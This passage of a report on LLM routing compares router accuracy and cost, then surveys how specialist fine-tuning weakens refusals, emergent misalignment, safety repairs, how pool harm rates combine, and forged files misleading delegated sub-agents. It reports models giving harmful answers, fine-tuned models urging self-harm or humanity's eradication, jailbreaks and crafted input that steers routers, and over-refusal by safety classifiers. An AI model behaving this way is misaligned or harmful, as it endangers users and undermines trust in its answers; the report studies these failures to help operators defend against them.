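| Avengers | 71.94% | None |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.10% | None |
| Oracle | 91.64% | None |

Avengers, the router with the highest score, is one of the simplest. Like UniRoute, it chooses a model by cluster, using 64 groups of similar training questions. MODEL-SAT, which fine-tunes a whole language model to do the routing, scored almost the same. RouterDC, which also trains billions of parameters, did worse than using Qwen3-8B for every question. Avengers does need an embedding model to compare questions, but replacing its 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters lowered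 its score by only 0.9 points.

Avengers beat the best single model by 3.9 points and recovered about 17% of the oracle gap. This is a little more than the strongest router recovered in the study by Shihab and colleagues, but the baseline was easier to beat. Li and colleagues used one model as the baseline for all 15 datasets, so a router could gain by learning that one model is better at code and another at mathematics. Shihab and colleagues used the best model for each benchmark as the baseline, so learning this gave their routers no advantage over it.

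Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five routers on each benchmark differed by only 0.22 points on average. A nearest-neighbor router averaged 76.95%, compared with 77.01% for the best router. Even the best results were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The researchers then tried ten times as much training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning on eight of the routers. Together these raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average.

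They attribute this to routers mostly learning which models are strong in general, not which one will get a particular query right. This works on queries that most of the pool can answer. But over half of the gap on every benchmark came from queries that only a few models answered correctly, and those models are often not the generally strong ones. Li and colleagues saw the same weakness in Avengers, which was correct on only 24.6% of the queries that at most three of the 20 small models got right.

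Better routers may therefore need more information than the query contains. Lu and colleagues suggest letting several models start their answers and giving the router these partial attempts. That could help, but the operator would have to pay for the attempts it discards.

### The type of task accounts for much of the gain

In the table above, a fixed assignment of one model to each dataset scored 73.10%, higher than any router. The assignment was made with hindsight, but it used no information about individual questions.

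The flagship pool gives a clearer example. The best single model, GPT-5, scored 65.96%, and the best router, Avengers-Pro, scored 68.58%. When Avengers-Pro ignored cost, its entire advantage came from three of the ten datasets. It scored 35.2% on SWE-Bench, a set of real software bugs, against GPT-5's 16.7%. It also led by about 9 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 6 on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. It did slightly worse than GPT-5 on each of the other seven. An operator who knew that GPT-5 was weak at fixing bugs in this setup could have gained much of the advantage with one handwritten rule that sent those queries to another model.

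*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea on 14 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 294 questions were divided evenly among seven types of task (such as mathematics, coding and tool use) and three languages (English, Korean and Hindi). Lee ran the test twice and counted an answer correct only if the model was right both times.

The best single model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274, a gap of 29. Assigning the best model to each type of task recovered 21 of those questions, and choosing by language as well recovered two more. That left six, most of them in coding, for a router that reads each query. Lee had planned to consider building such a router if the gap was at least 5 percentage points. The gap was nearly 10, but Lee decided against it because routing by task type and language left so few questions to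 recover.

These figures probably overstate what a fixed table can do. Lee chose the best model for each type of task using the same questions that measured the result, so some of the 21 may be luck. Each type of task also came from a single dataset, so the table may partly reflect the peculiarities of those datasets. Between the two runs, 5.37% of the individual results changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although the settings were identical. A lead of two or three questions on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence for a router.

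### Choosing the best single model in hindsight

Many studies identify the best single model by taking the highest score on the test. This is a mistake, because the top score usually includes some luck. Suppose ten models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, take a test of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 77% on average. A router with a true accuracy of 73% would seem less accurate than the best single model, although it is more accurate than all ten.

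Choosing the baseline in hindsight therefore makes it look too strong, which on average understates the oracle gap and the router's gain. Shihab and colleagues prove this for the oracle gap. The same error affects comparisons of harm rates, because the model that looks safest on a test may have done well partly by chance.

The choice of best model also makes results look more certain than they are. For the gap of 9.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a standard calculation, which assumes the researchers picked the best model in advance, gives an interval of 6.6 to 13.6 points. After correcting for the choice, Shihab and colleagues get 1.6 to 18.1. In their earlier pilot, with four models and 100 to 150 questions per benchmark, the corrected interval excluded zero on only one of three benchmarks.

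Researchers can also err in the router's favor by trying many routers or settings on the test questions and reporting the best. *LLMRouterBench* contains both errors, since it picks the best single model in hindsight but also reports some routers at their peak score on the test set. It's hard to say which effect is larger. Researchers can avoid both errors by choosing the single model and the router on one set of questions and comparing them on another.

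With strong models, it can even be unclear which one is best. In Lee's main count, Claude Opus 5 beat the runner-up by one question. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring, five different models came first.

The evidence that routing improves quality is fairly weak. Good routers tend to beat the best single model on benchmarks, usually by one to four points, but the most careful test could not rule out a gain of zero. These tests also favor routers because the training and test questions came from the same datasets. In real use, users ask about new subjects and providers update their models. Shihab and colleagues advise retesting both the pool and the router when this happens. An operator considering adding a model with little safety training to improve answers can realistically expect a gain of a few points.

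### The same quality for less money

The evidence for savings is better. In the flagship pool of Li and colleagues, GPT-5 alone answered 65.96% of the test questions correctly and cost $125.60. One setting of Avengers-Pro reached 66.21% for $87.34, and the best setting matched GPT-5's accuracy for 31.7% less. RouteLLM was more accurate than GPT-5, at 67.67%, and cost 11% less.

Other routers saved money only by giving worse answers. The FrugalGPT cascade, which had matched the best single model in its original tests, cost less than half as much as GPT-5 here but scored 59.71%. OpenRouter's automatic router averaged 49.67%, 24.7% below GPT-5 in relative terms and lower than choosing at random from the researchers' pool. It chose from its own, larger pool, which included GPT-5. The test dates from around the end of 2025, so the service may have improved since.

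Routing also saved running time in Shihab and colleagues' pool of small models. FrugalGPT did better in this pool, matching the best single model's average accuracy in 62% of the running time. Avengers-Pro was about one point more accurate than that model and took 68% of the running time. In Lee's test, routing by a fixed table based on task type and language answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while Claude Opus 5 answered 245 for $7.69.

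But a router that costs less than the most expensive model may not cost less than a well-chosen single model of similar quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 244 questions right in the same test, one fewer than Claude Opus 5, and its list price per token is 15% of Opus 5's. Its actual cost also depends on how much text it writes.

Measurements from products in use come from the companies that sell them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, compared its router with single models by giving them to different groups of users. It reports that the router's "Intelligence" mode cost about 60% less than Claude Fable and came close to it in user satisfaction, but didn't beat it. It also reports about 15% higher satisfaction than with Claude Opus 4.8, at nearly the same cost.

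Cursor argues that these tests are better than benchmarks because they include the cost of switching models mid-conversation. But they can miss hidden bugs, because a programmer can be satisfied with code that contains one.

The cloud company Cloudflare released its Auto Router as a public test version in the autumn of 2026. Its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) says that customers can "dramatically cut AI spend while maintaining performance". Cloudflare's own benchmark supports only the claim about spending. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten points lower. The router uses a classifier that scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, context dependence and stakes. According to InfoQ, practitioners have questioned whether it can keep track of the stakes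 during a long agent session.

A lower success rate can be worth the savings if failures cost little. Suppose 100 tasks cost $300 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $100 with the router. The extra $200 buys ten more successes, at $20 each. The router is probably the better choice for drafting routine emails. Claude Opus 5.5 would be cheaper overall for changes to a payment system, where one failure could take an engineer all day to repair.

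## What specialist training does to a model's safety

A specialist may add a few points of accuracy to a pool but refuse far fewer harmful requests than the model it came from, even when its training data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which cites their work and several later papers, as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety.

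The effect of specialist training on a model's safety depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight open chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-8B, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began listing steps after training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, but still refused when it was instead given the same amount of training on arithmetic word problems.

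Most of the runs used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The table covers the LoRA runs for seven of the models, each trained three times on each dataset. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if the harm rate rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Training data | Contents | Runs that weakened refusal |
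|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | Instructions and answers written by people | 18 of 21 |
| Code Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code Alpaca. All three GSM8K cases came from the same model, OLMo-2-13B. A medical specialist trained only on exam questions might therefore keep refusing harmful requests. But most products need a specialist that can also explain a diagnosis or draft a letter, and the training data for those tasks is probably more like Alpaca.

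Training all of a model's weights damaged safety more than LoRA did, with harm rates between 41% and 84% in the two models tested this way. Changing only the random seed changed the harm rate by up to 26 percentage points, so a builder who retrains a specialist on the same data still has to test it again.

### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers more probable. If x is a request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of its example answer, training reduces this sum:

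loss = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

The training loss has no term that rewards refusal. If every example answer starts helping at once, training makes the model more likely to do the same, and this can carry over to requests unlike those in the training data. Refusals are especially easy to weaken because they depend so much on how a reply begins. Cao and colleagues cite earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

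A weaker refusal could mean that the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it still does but answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured this activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which is a formatting marker.

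At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer, the separation between the two groups fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the models that still refused. The harmful requests a model complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

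This suggests that the models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but that it had less influence on the activity from which they produce the first word. But a probe can show only what information is present, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that this change causes the weaker refusals. A probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm, also got worse just before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general. On requests from sources the probes had not been fitted to, the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% in the models with weakened refusal.

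### Medical specialists and the models they came from

The fairest test of specialist training compares a specialist with the model it was trained from. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical requests on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, many of them framed as professional or educational. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests. UltraMedical, a medical specialist trained from it, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and 47.5% of its answers contained concrete instructions someone could follow. But another medical specialist trained from the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 200.

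Medical training also lowered safety in most other comparisons. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test with several turns of conversation, Qwen3-32B scored 6.40 for safety and its medical version scored 4.85. The drop was smaller for the 8B models. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested for bias rather than refusals by changing a patient's demographic details and checking whether the model's judgment changed. Qwen3-8B gave biased judgments in 6 of 40 pairs of cases and its medical version in 13, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

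But a specialist's results can reverse from one safety test to another, so an operator can't assume that a specialist that passed one test will pass a different one. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical consistently safer than its general counterpart, the opposite of the MedHarm result. Three other medical families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) were less safe than their general counterparts.

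The damage can also be modest. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on medicine, law and finance. Among the models that already had safety training, harm rates rose by 3.3 points on average. The largest average rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma-2 2B on medicine. This fits the pattern in the table above, since much of the training data consisted of multiple-choice questions and classification tasks. An earlier version of the scoring wrongly suggested that one model's safety had collapsed. The program missed refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model used a curly one.

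### SOSBench and its six specialists

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence by testing models on dangerous requests that take scientific knowledge to understand. It has 500 requests in each of six fields: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology.

The researchers started with terms that regulators and standards bodies class as hazardous, such as explosives with the highest rating for instability. They looked up other names for each one, including trade names and chemical formulas, so that a model would need some expertise to recognize it. They put the terms into templates for harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the results for variety. Finally, they tried the requests on three small models and kept those that could draw out a harmful answer. An AI judge, GPT-5, scored the main tests.

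The harm rates below are averages over all six fields. The general models date from late 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Type | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B-SLERP | Biomedical specialist | 91.5% |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | Medical specialist | 75.2% |
| Intern-S1 | Specialist in several sciences | 72.9% |
| Llama3.1-70B-ShiningValiant2 | Specialist in several sciences | 71.8% |
| PsychoCounsel-Llama3-8B | Psychology specialist | 61.7% |
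| ChemDFM-v1.5-8B | Chemistry specialist | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 84.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | General | 80.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | General | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | General | 10.6% |

All six specialists had far higher harm rates than the safest general models, but several general models had rates just as high. Only BioMistral had a higher rate than all 26 general models in the main comparison. The gap between developers is therefore at least as large as the gap between specialists and general models, and adding a general model from a developer whose models have high harm rates could make a pool less safe.

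Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the specialists' results. Further training on texts from a field may erode a model's existing safety, which they suggest happened to BioMistral. Or a developer may start from a base model, which has had no safety training, and add too little, as they suggest happened with Med-LLaMA. Both explanations are plausible, but SOSBench can't confirm either because the researchers didn't test the specialists alongside the models they were built from. The closest comparison is between ShiningValiant2, at 71.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly newer relative of the model ShiningValiant2 was built from, at 54.5%.

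Some parent models also had weak safety before specialist training. Mistral's 7B chat model gave unsafe answers 38.9% of the time on MedHarm, so BioMistral may have had little safety to lose. The way the researchers selected requests may also have biased the results against the smaller specialists, because one of the three models used for the selection was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of several of them.

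### Emergent misalignment

Weakened refusal makes a model more willing to help with what a user asks. Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training on bad examples from one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones, even when nobody asks it to. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves or called for humanity's eradication. Models trained on secure code didn't do this.

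Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the size of the effect depended on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that the effect's discoverers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

In their own replication, Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, trained copies on secure code, and compared how they completed 240 neutral sentences. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models showed it in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 open models. Part of that last result is less surprising, because many of the test sentences concerned safety and harm, which are close to what the models had just learned.

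Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this overlap by removing test items on the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a bad behavior before training and r′ the rate after it, their score for the change is

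Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that goes from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible result.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models were the least affected, but it isn't certain that newer models are more resistant, because Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design and LoRA may have changed less of it. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it was affected, although Schreiber and Goldstein had found a strong one.

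Other results vary just as much. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this effect is brittle and can depend on details as minor as the length of the example answers.

Ordinary specialist training should rarely cause emergent misalignment. The best evidence comes from Domingues and colleagues, who trained control models on the same prompts as 12 of their datasets, but with good answers instead of bad ones. These models showed almost no increase in bad behavior. Harmless data weakens refusal much more often than it causes emergent misalignment, and did so in 84 of the 138 models that Cao and colleagues trained.

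This is rare but possible. A dataset scraped from the web could contain bad medical or financial advice that nobody noticed, and these experiments don't establish how much of it would be needed to produce the effect. Domingues and colleagues also cite cases in which other researchers produced the effect with examples that each looked innocent.

Stopping the training early often helps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model as it trained on insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, they found a copy that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no emergent misalignment. They found no such copy when models trained on reckless medical advice. Other remedies may partly hide the problem. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one group found that three common remedies reduced the bad behavior, but it could return in particular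 contexts, including harmless ones.

### The argument that specialists are easier to make safe

Some researchers think specialists would make AI systems safer. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue for "expert orchestration", in which independent judge models rate many specialist and general models, and a router uses the ratings to pick one for each query. Their argument deserves an answer, although six of the ten authors work at Martian, a routing company, and so have a commercial interest in the idea.

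They compare fixing a general model to asking a family doctor to perform brain surgery. A fix for one field often harms another because both depend on the same weights. They argue that specialist models are easier to fix because a narrow field has fewer inputs to test and clearer standards for a good answer, and human experts can concentrate on it. Improving the law model also leaves the medical model unchanged. If a model proves untrustworthy, the operator can replace it.

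Testing whether a specialist is good at its job involves fewer inputs than testing a general model, since a legal model, for example, needs good answers only to legal questions. But a deployed specialist accepts any text, so for safety it has as many possible inputs as a general model. On SOSBench, the psychology model PsychoCounsel gave harmful answers to 78.0% of the pharmacology requests, and the chemistry model ChemDFM to 88.0%. ChemDFM's lowest rate, 45.4%, was in chemistry. Testing each specialist only in its own field would have missed its worst results.

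A router could send each specialist only queries from its field, so that each would need safety testing only in that field. This works as long as the router sorts queries correctly, but a user who wants a dangerous answer can word the request to mislead it. Every specialist in the pool therefore needs a full safety test, so routing does little to reduce the testing required.

Standards are clearer for correctness than for refusal. A medical exam question has a right answer, but it is much harder to say when a doctor's question about sedative doses becomes one a model should refuse. Such decisions take more judgment in a specialist field than in ordinary conversation.

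The argument about repairs is stronger. Separate models have separate weights, so retraining one can't damage another, and replacing a bad model is easier than correcting it. But repairing a specialist can still have side effects within that specialist. Quirke and colleagues also acknowledge that many specialists will be derived from general models. Most of these will have been fine-tuned, and Quirke and colleagues cite the side effects of fine-tuning as a reason not to keep patching general models. Their list of opposing views covers cost, delay and market power, but not the loss of safety during specialist training.

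### Safety examples in the training data

A developer can mix examples of safe behavior into the specialist's training data. The medical model Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B was trained on such examples and gave unsafe answers to 23.9% of the MedHarm requests, compared with 59.7% for its base model. Almost any training as an assistant might have lowered the rate, though, because base models haven't learned to refuse anything. Meta's own chat version of the same base model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the requests.

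Paramkusham tested the method more directly by adding up to 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations published by Anthropic. In the models with prior safety training, harm rates rose by 9.6 points on average and by as much as 45 points in single cases. The choice of examples may be the cause, since HH-RLHF contains many ordinary helpful replies as well as refusals. The comparison was also uneven, because the law and finance models in this group trained on about four times as much field-specific data as the others. The method may still work, but developers can't assume that data labeled as safe will make a model safer.

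### Repairs after specialist training

In the same experiments, repeating safety training after the specialist training barely changed harm rates. Paramkusham used 5,000 pairs of better and worse replies to teach each specialist to prefer the better ones. Training a separate set of safety weights and adding it to the specialist also had little effect on harm, and it lowered Gemma-2 2B's score on a truthfulness test by 4 points.

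A direct edit to the weights has worked better. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, introduced a method called SPECTRA. It starts from the original model's refusal direction, a pattern found by subtracting the model's average internal activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. SPECTRA then changes a weight matrix W in the specialist as follows:

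W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

Here r is the refusal direction, W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful prompts, and α sets the strength of the edit. A harmful prompt activates W̃ strongly, so the edit pushes the model toward refusing. The extra term should be close to zero on a harmless prompt.

The table gives each specialist's harm rate on dangerous requests from its own field. The last column gives the change in how often it refused when given 1,000 everyday instructions.

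| Specialist | Harm rate before | Harm rate after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 points |

Scores on tests of field knowledge changed by 3.3 points at most. The finance version of Gemma 2 improved the most but also had the largest loss, 5 points on a general reading test. SPECTRA gave less protection against deliberate attacks. One automated jailbreak still succeeded 43% of the time against the law model and 47% against the Llama 2 finance model.

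These are small, old models, and Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the settings for each one. Everyday instructions are also an easy test of over-refusal. A repaired medical model might still refuse a nurse's question about the maximum dose of morphine. Still, it is encouraging that a direction taken from the original model works in the specialist. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning leaves much of the information about harm in place.

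### Safeguards around the specialist

An operator can also leave the specialist unchanged and put a safety classifier in front of it. The classifier has its own weights, so specialist training can't weaken it, and one classifier can protect every model in the pool. On MedHarm, OpenBioLLM-8B gave unsafe answers 61.8% of the time. When Li and colleagues put Llama Guard, a small open classifier from Meta, in front of the model, the rate fell to 0.1%. With OpenAI's moderation service, it fell only to 34.0%.

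Llama Guard caught 98.6% of the dangerous requests but also blocked 6 to 7% of 1,000 harmless medical exam questions. OpenAI's service caught 46% of the dangerous requests and blocked at most 0.2% of the harmless questions. At those rates, if a hospital's assistant received 100,000 queries, 100 of them dangerous, Llama Guard would stop about 99 dangerous queries and 6,000 to 7,000 harmless ones. OpenAI's service would stop 46 dangerous queries and no more than about 200 harmless ones.

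Blocking also takes away useful replies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually refused the dangerous requests well, often with safe advice or a suggestion to seek help, and its refusals scored 96.2 out of 100. With Llama Guard in front of it, the score fell to 1.3 because users received a standard refusal instead. A person asking about a lethal dose may badly need the advice that the standard refusal leaves out.

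As another safeguard, Cao and colleagues suggest running the original model's probe on the specialist's internal activity. This needs no second model, but it requires access to the specialist's weights, and the threshold is hard to set. The researchers tested the probes on the original models, using requests from new sources. The probes caught only 27 to 51% of the harmful requests when read at the end of the request. They caught 97 to 99% when read just before the answer, but then they also flagged 47 to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful.

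## How the safety of the parts adds up to the safety of the system

Even after repairs like these, the models in a pool will usually have different harm rates. If the router sends each request to one model, the harm rate of the whole system is a weighted average of theirs:

system harm rate = s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + sₙhₙ

Here s₁ is the share of harmful requests that the router sends to model 1, and h₁ is the share of those requests that model 1 answers harmfully. The other models' s and h are defined the same way, and all the values of s add up to one.

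Suppose a pool contains a general aligned model with a harm rate of 1% and two specialists with harm rates of 20% and 40%. If the router sends 90% of harmful requests to the general model, 7% to the first specialist and 3% to the second, the result is

(0.90 × 1%) + (0.07 × 20%) + (0.03 × 40%) = 0.9% + 1.4% + 1.2% = 3.5%

The specialists receive only a tenth of the harmful requests but give about three quarters of the harmful answers.

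### Where the harmful requests go

An operator might take the 90/7/3 split from its traffic logs, but nearly all of that traffic is harmless. A router that sorts by subject will tend to send a request for a poison to the chemistry model, so specialists can attract a much larger share of harmful requests than of ordinary ones. If the split on harmful requests is really 40/40/20, the result is

(0.40 × 1%) + (0.40 × 20%) + (0.20 × 40%) = 0.4% + 8% + 8% = 16.4%

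This is nearly five times the first estimate, although none of the models has changed. The difference would barely be visible in the logs, because if one query in a thousand is harmful, the split of all traffic moves only from 90/7/3 to about 89.95/7.03/3.02. The operator therefore has to measure the split on harmful requests separately, by sending known ones through the router and counting how many each model receives.

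Kassem and colleagues found that the two splits can differ greatly. The table shows the share of each kind of request that five routers sent to the stronger of two models. The first three routers are versions of RouteLLM, and the last two are commercial routers from Amazon.

| Router | Simple programming | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 45% | 8% |
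| Language model as classifier | 92% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, choosing between Meta models | 32% | 75% | 69% |
| Amazon, choosing between Anthropic models | 30% | 70% | 10% |

The matrix factorization router sent every simple programming question to GPT-4o, the stronger model, but only 4% of the harmful requests. When the harmful requests were in plain language, GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer and the weaker model, Mistral-7B, always did. By the formula, the system's harm rate on these plain-language requests is 96%. Using the split on programming questions instead would have given 0%. The test had only 50 harmful requests and the models are old, but the gap is too large to be chance.

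The values of h need the same care, because a model's average on a safety test may not apply to the requests the router sends it. The chemistry specialist ChemDFM, for example, was far less safe on SOSBench's pharmacology requests than on its chemistry requests, so its h depends on the mix it receives. Safeguards change h too. In data that Bhatti and Vaddina analyzed, attacks hidden in the material an agent was reading succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time with no defense and 6.8% with the strongest one. They conclude that each member of a pool should be a model together with its defense.

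### Users who try more than once

The weighted average describes people who send a request once and accept whichever model they get, but not someone determined to get a harmful answer. In the example, a person who always reached the weakest model would face a harm rate of 40%, however few requests that model normally receives. This is a realistic concern, since *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports that crafted input can influence which model a router picks.

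Someone who gets a separate try at each model does better still, because the request fails only if all three models refuse it. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (0.99 × 0.80 × 0.60) = 1 − 0.475 = 52.5%

By this measure, the pool is less safe than its weakest member. Adding another model can't lower the figure, even if the new model is very safe, because it gives the person one more try. The person may not even have to resend the request, since a cascade that treats a refusal as a failed answer automatically passes the request from model to model.

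Independence is a strong assumption. If the models' failures overlap completely, so that the 40% specialist answers every request that either of the others would answer, trying all three gets answers to 40% of requests. If the failures don't overlap at all, it gets answers to 61%. The true figure is probably between 40% and the 52.5% expected under independence, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding models worked through long chains of requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. But both results concern wrong answers, and harmful ones might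 overlap less.

Some evidence on harmful answers comes from Bhatti and Vaddina, who scored 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They drew 200 random pairs of models and reported average harm rates. The other figures in the table can be calculated from those rates.

| How the system handles each request | Average harm rate |
|---|---|
| A perfect router picks a model that gives a harmless answer, if either does | 15.7% |
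| The safer model of the pair answers everything | 21.6% |
| A coin toss picks the model | 33.2% |
| The less safe model answers everything | 44.8% |
| The user tries both models | 50.6% |

The harm rates of the two models in a pair add up to 66.3% on average, and both models give a harmful answer to 15.7% of requests, so at least one does so for 66.3% − 15.7% = 50.6%. If the failures were independent, both models would fail on only about 11% of requests, and trying both would produce a harmful answer about 55% of the time. The overlap therefore makes the system slightly safer than it would be if failures were independent. But trying both models still produces a harmful answer about 6 percentage points more often than trying only the less safe one.

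A router that chooses between two models by coin toss, or by any other method that ignores what the request says, gives the system a safety rate between the two models' own rates. A router that reads requests can do better than the safer model or worse than the less safe one, depending on how often it sends requests to a model that handles them safely. Builders of safety-aware routers have tried to get close to the perfect router, but whether a real one can is a separate question.

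People can also retry a request on a single model, which may answer differently each time. If a model with a 1% harm rate decided at random on each attempt, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 7.7% of the time. If it always answered the same 1% of requests and refused the rest, repeating a request would not change the result. A fair comparison between a pool and a single model should therefore allow the same number of attempts on both.

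An operator can lower the harm rate by releasing an answer only if all three models would have given one. If the models fail independently, the rate would fall to 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.40, or 0.08%. But refusals of harmless requests would then accumulate. If the system has a 1% chance of refusing each step of a harmless 20-step automated task, and any refusal stops the task, 18% of such tasks will fail.

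### When a weaker model reads for a stronger one

In the cases above, one model handles a request from start to finish, but AI agents often divide the work. A lead model plans the task and gives parts of it to sub-agents, which may run on cheaper models. The lead model may then write an answer without having seen the evidence for it.

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested what this does in Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote 180 short fictional stories, each with a question that had two possible answers. For each story, they created a store of files with a genuine record of the right answer and at least one forged record supporting the wrong one. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated earlier than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

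An error counted only if the system answered correctly without the forgery. The results therefore measure how often false information misleads a system, which is a different failure from helping with a harmful request.

The lead model searched the files itself in one condition and had to leave the search to a weaker sub-agent in another. In a third, the sub-agent was the same model as the lead. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the lead and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the weaker model, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, respectively. The table gives the number of errors in 180 cases, with a dash where Wang and Mannby didn't run the condition.

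| Product | Type of forgery | Lead model reads | Weaker model works alone | Weaker model reads for the lead | Equal model reads for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Several types combined | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction notice without the flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
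| Codex | Archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex | Several types combined | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice without the flaws | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | The same claim repeated in several files | 0 | – | 0 | – |

In Claude Code, with the combined forgeries, Opus 5 made one error when it read the files itself, 75 when Haiku 4.5 read them, and none when another copy of Opus 5 did. When the store had no forgeries, delegation caused no errors in either product. A third system, a simple program that Wang and Mannby wrote, gave similar results, with 553 errors in 900 cases for weaker readers and 11 in 540 for equally strong ones.

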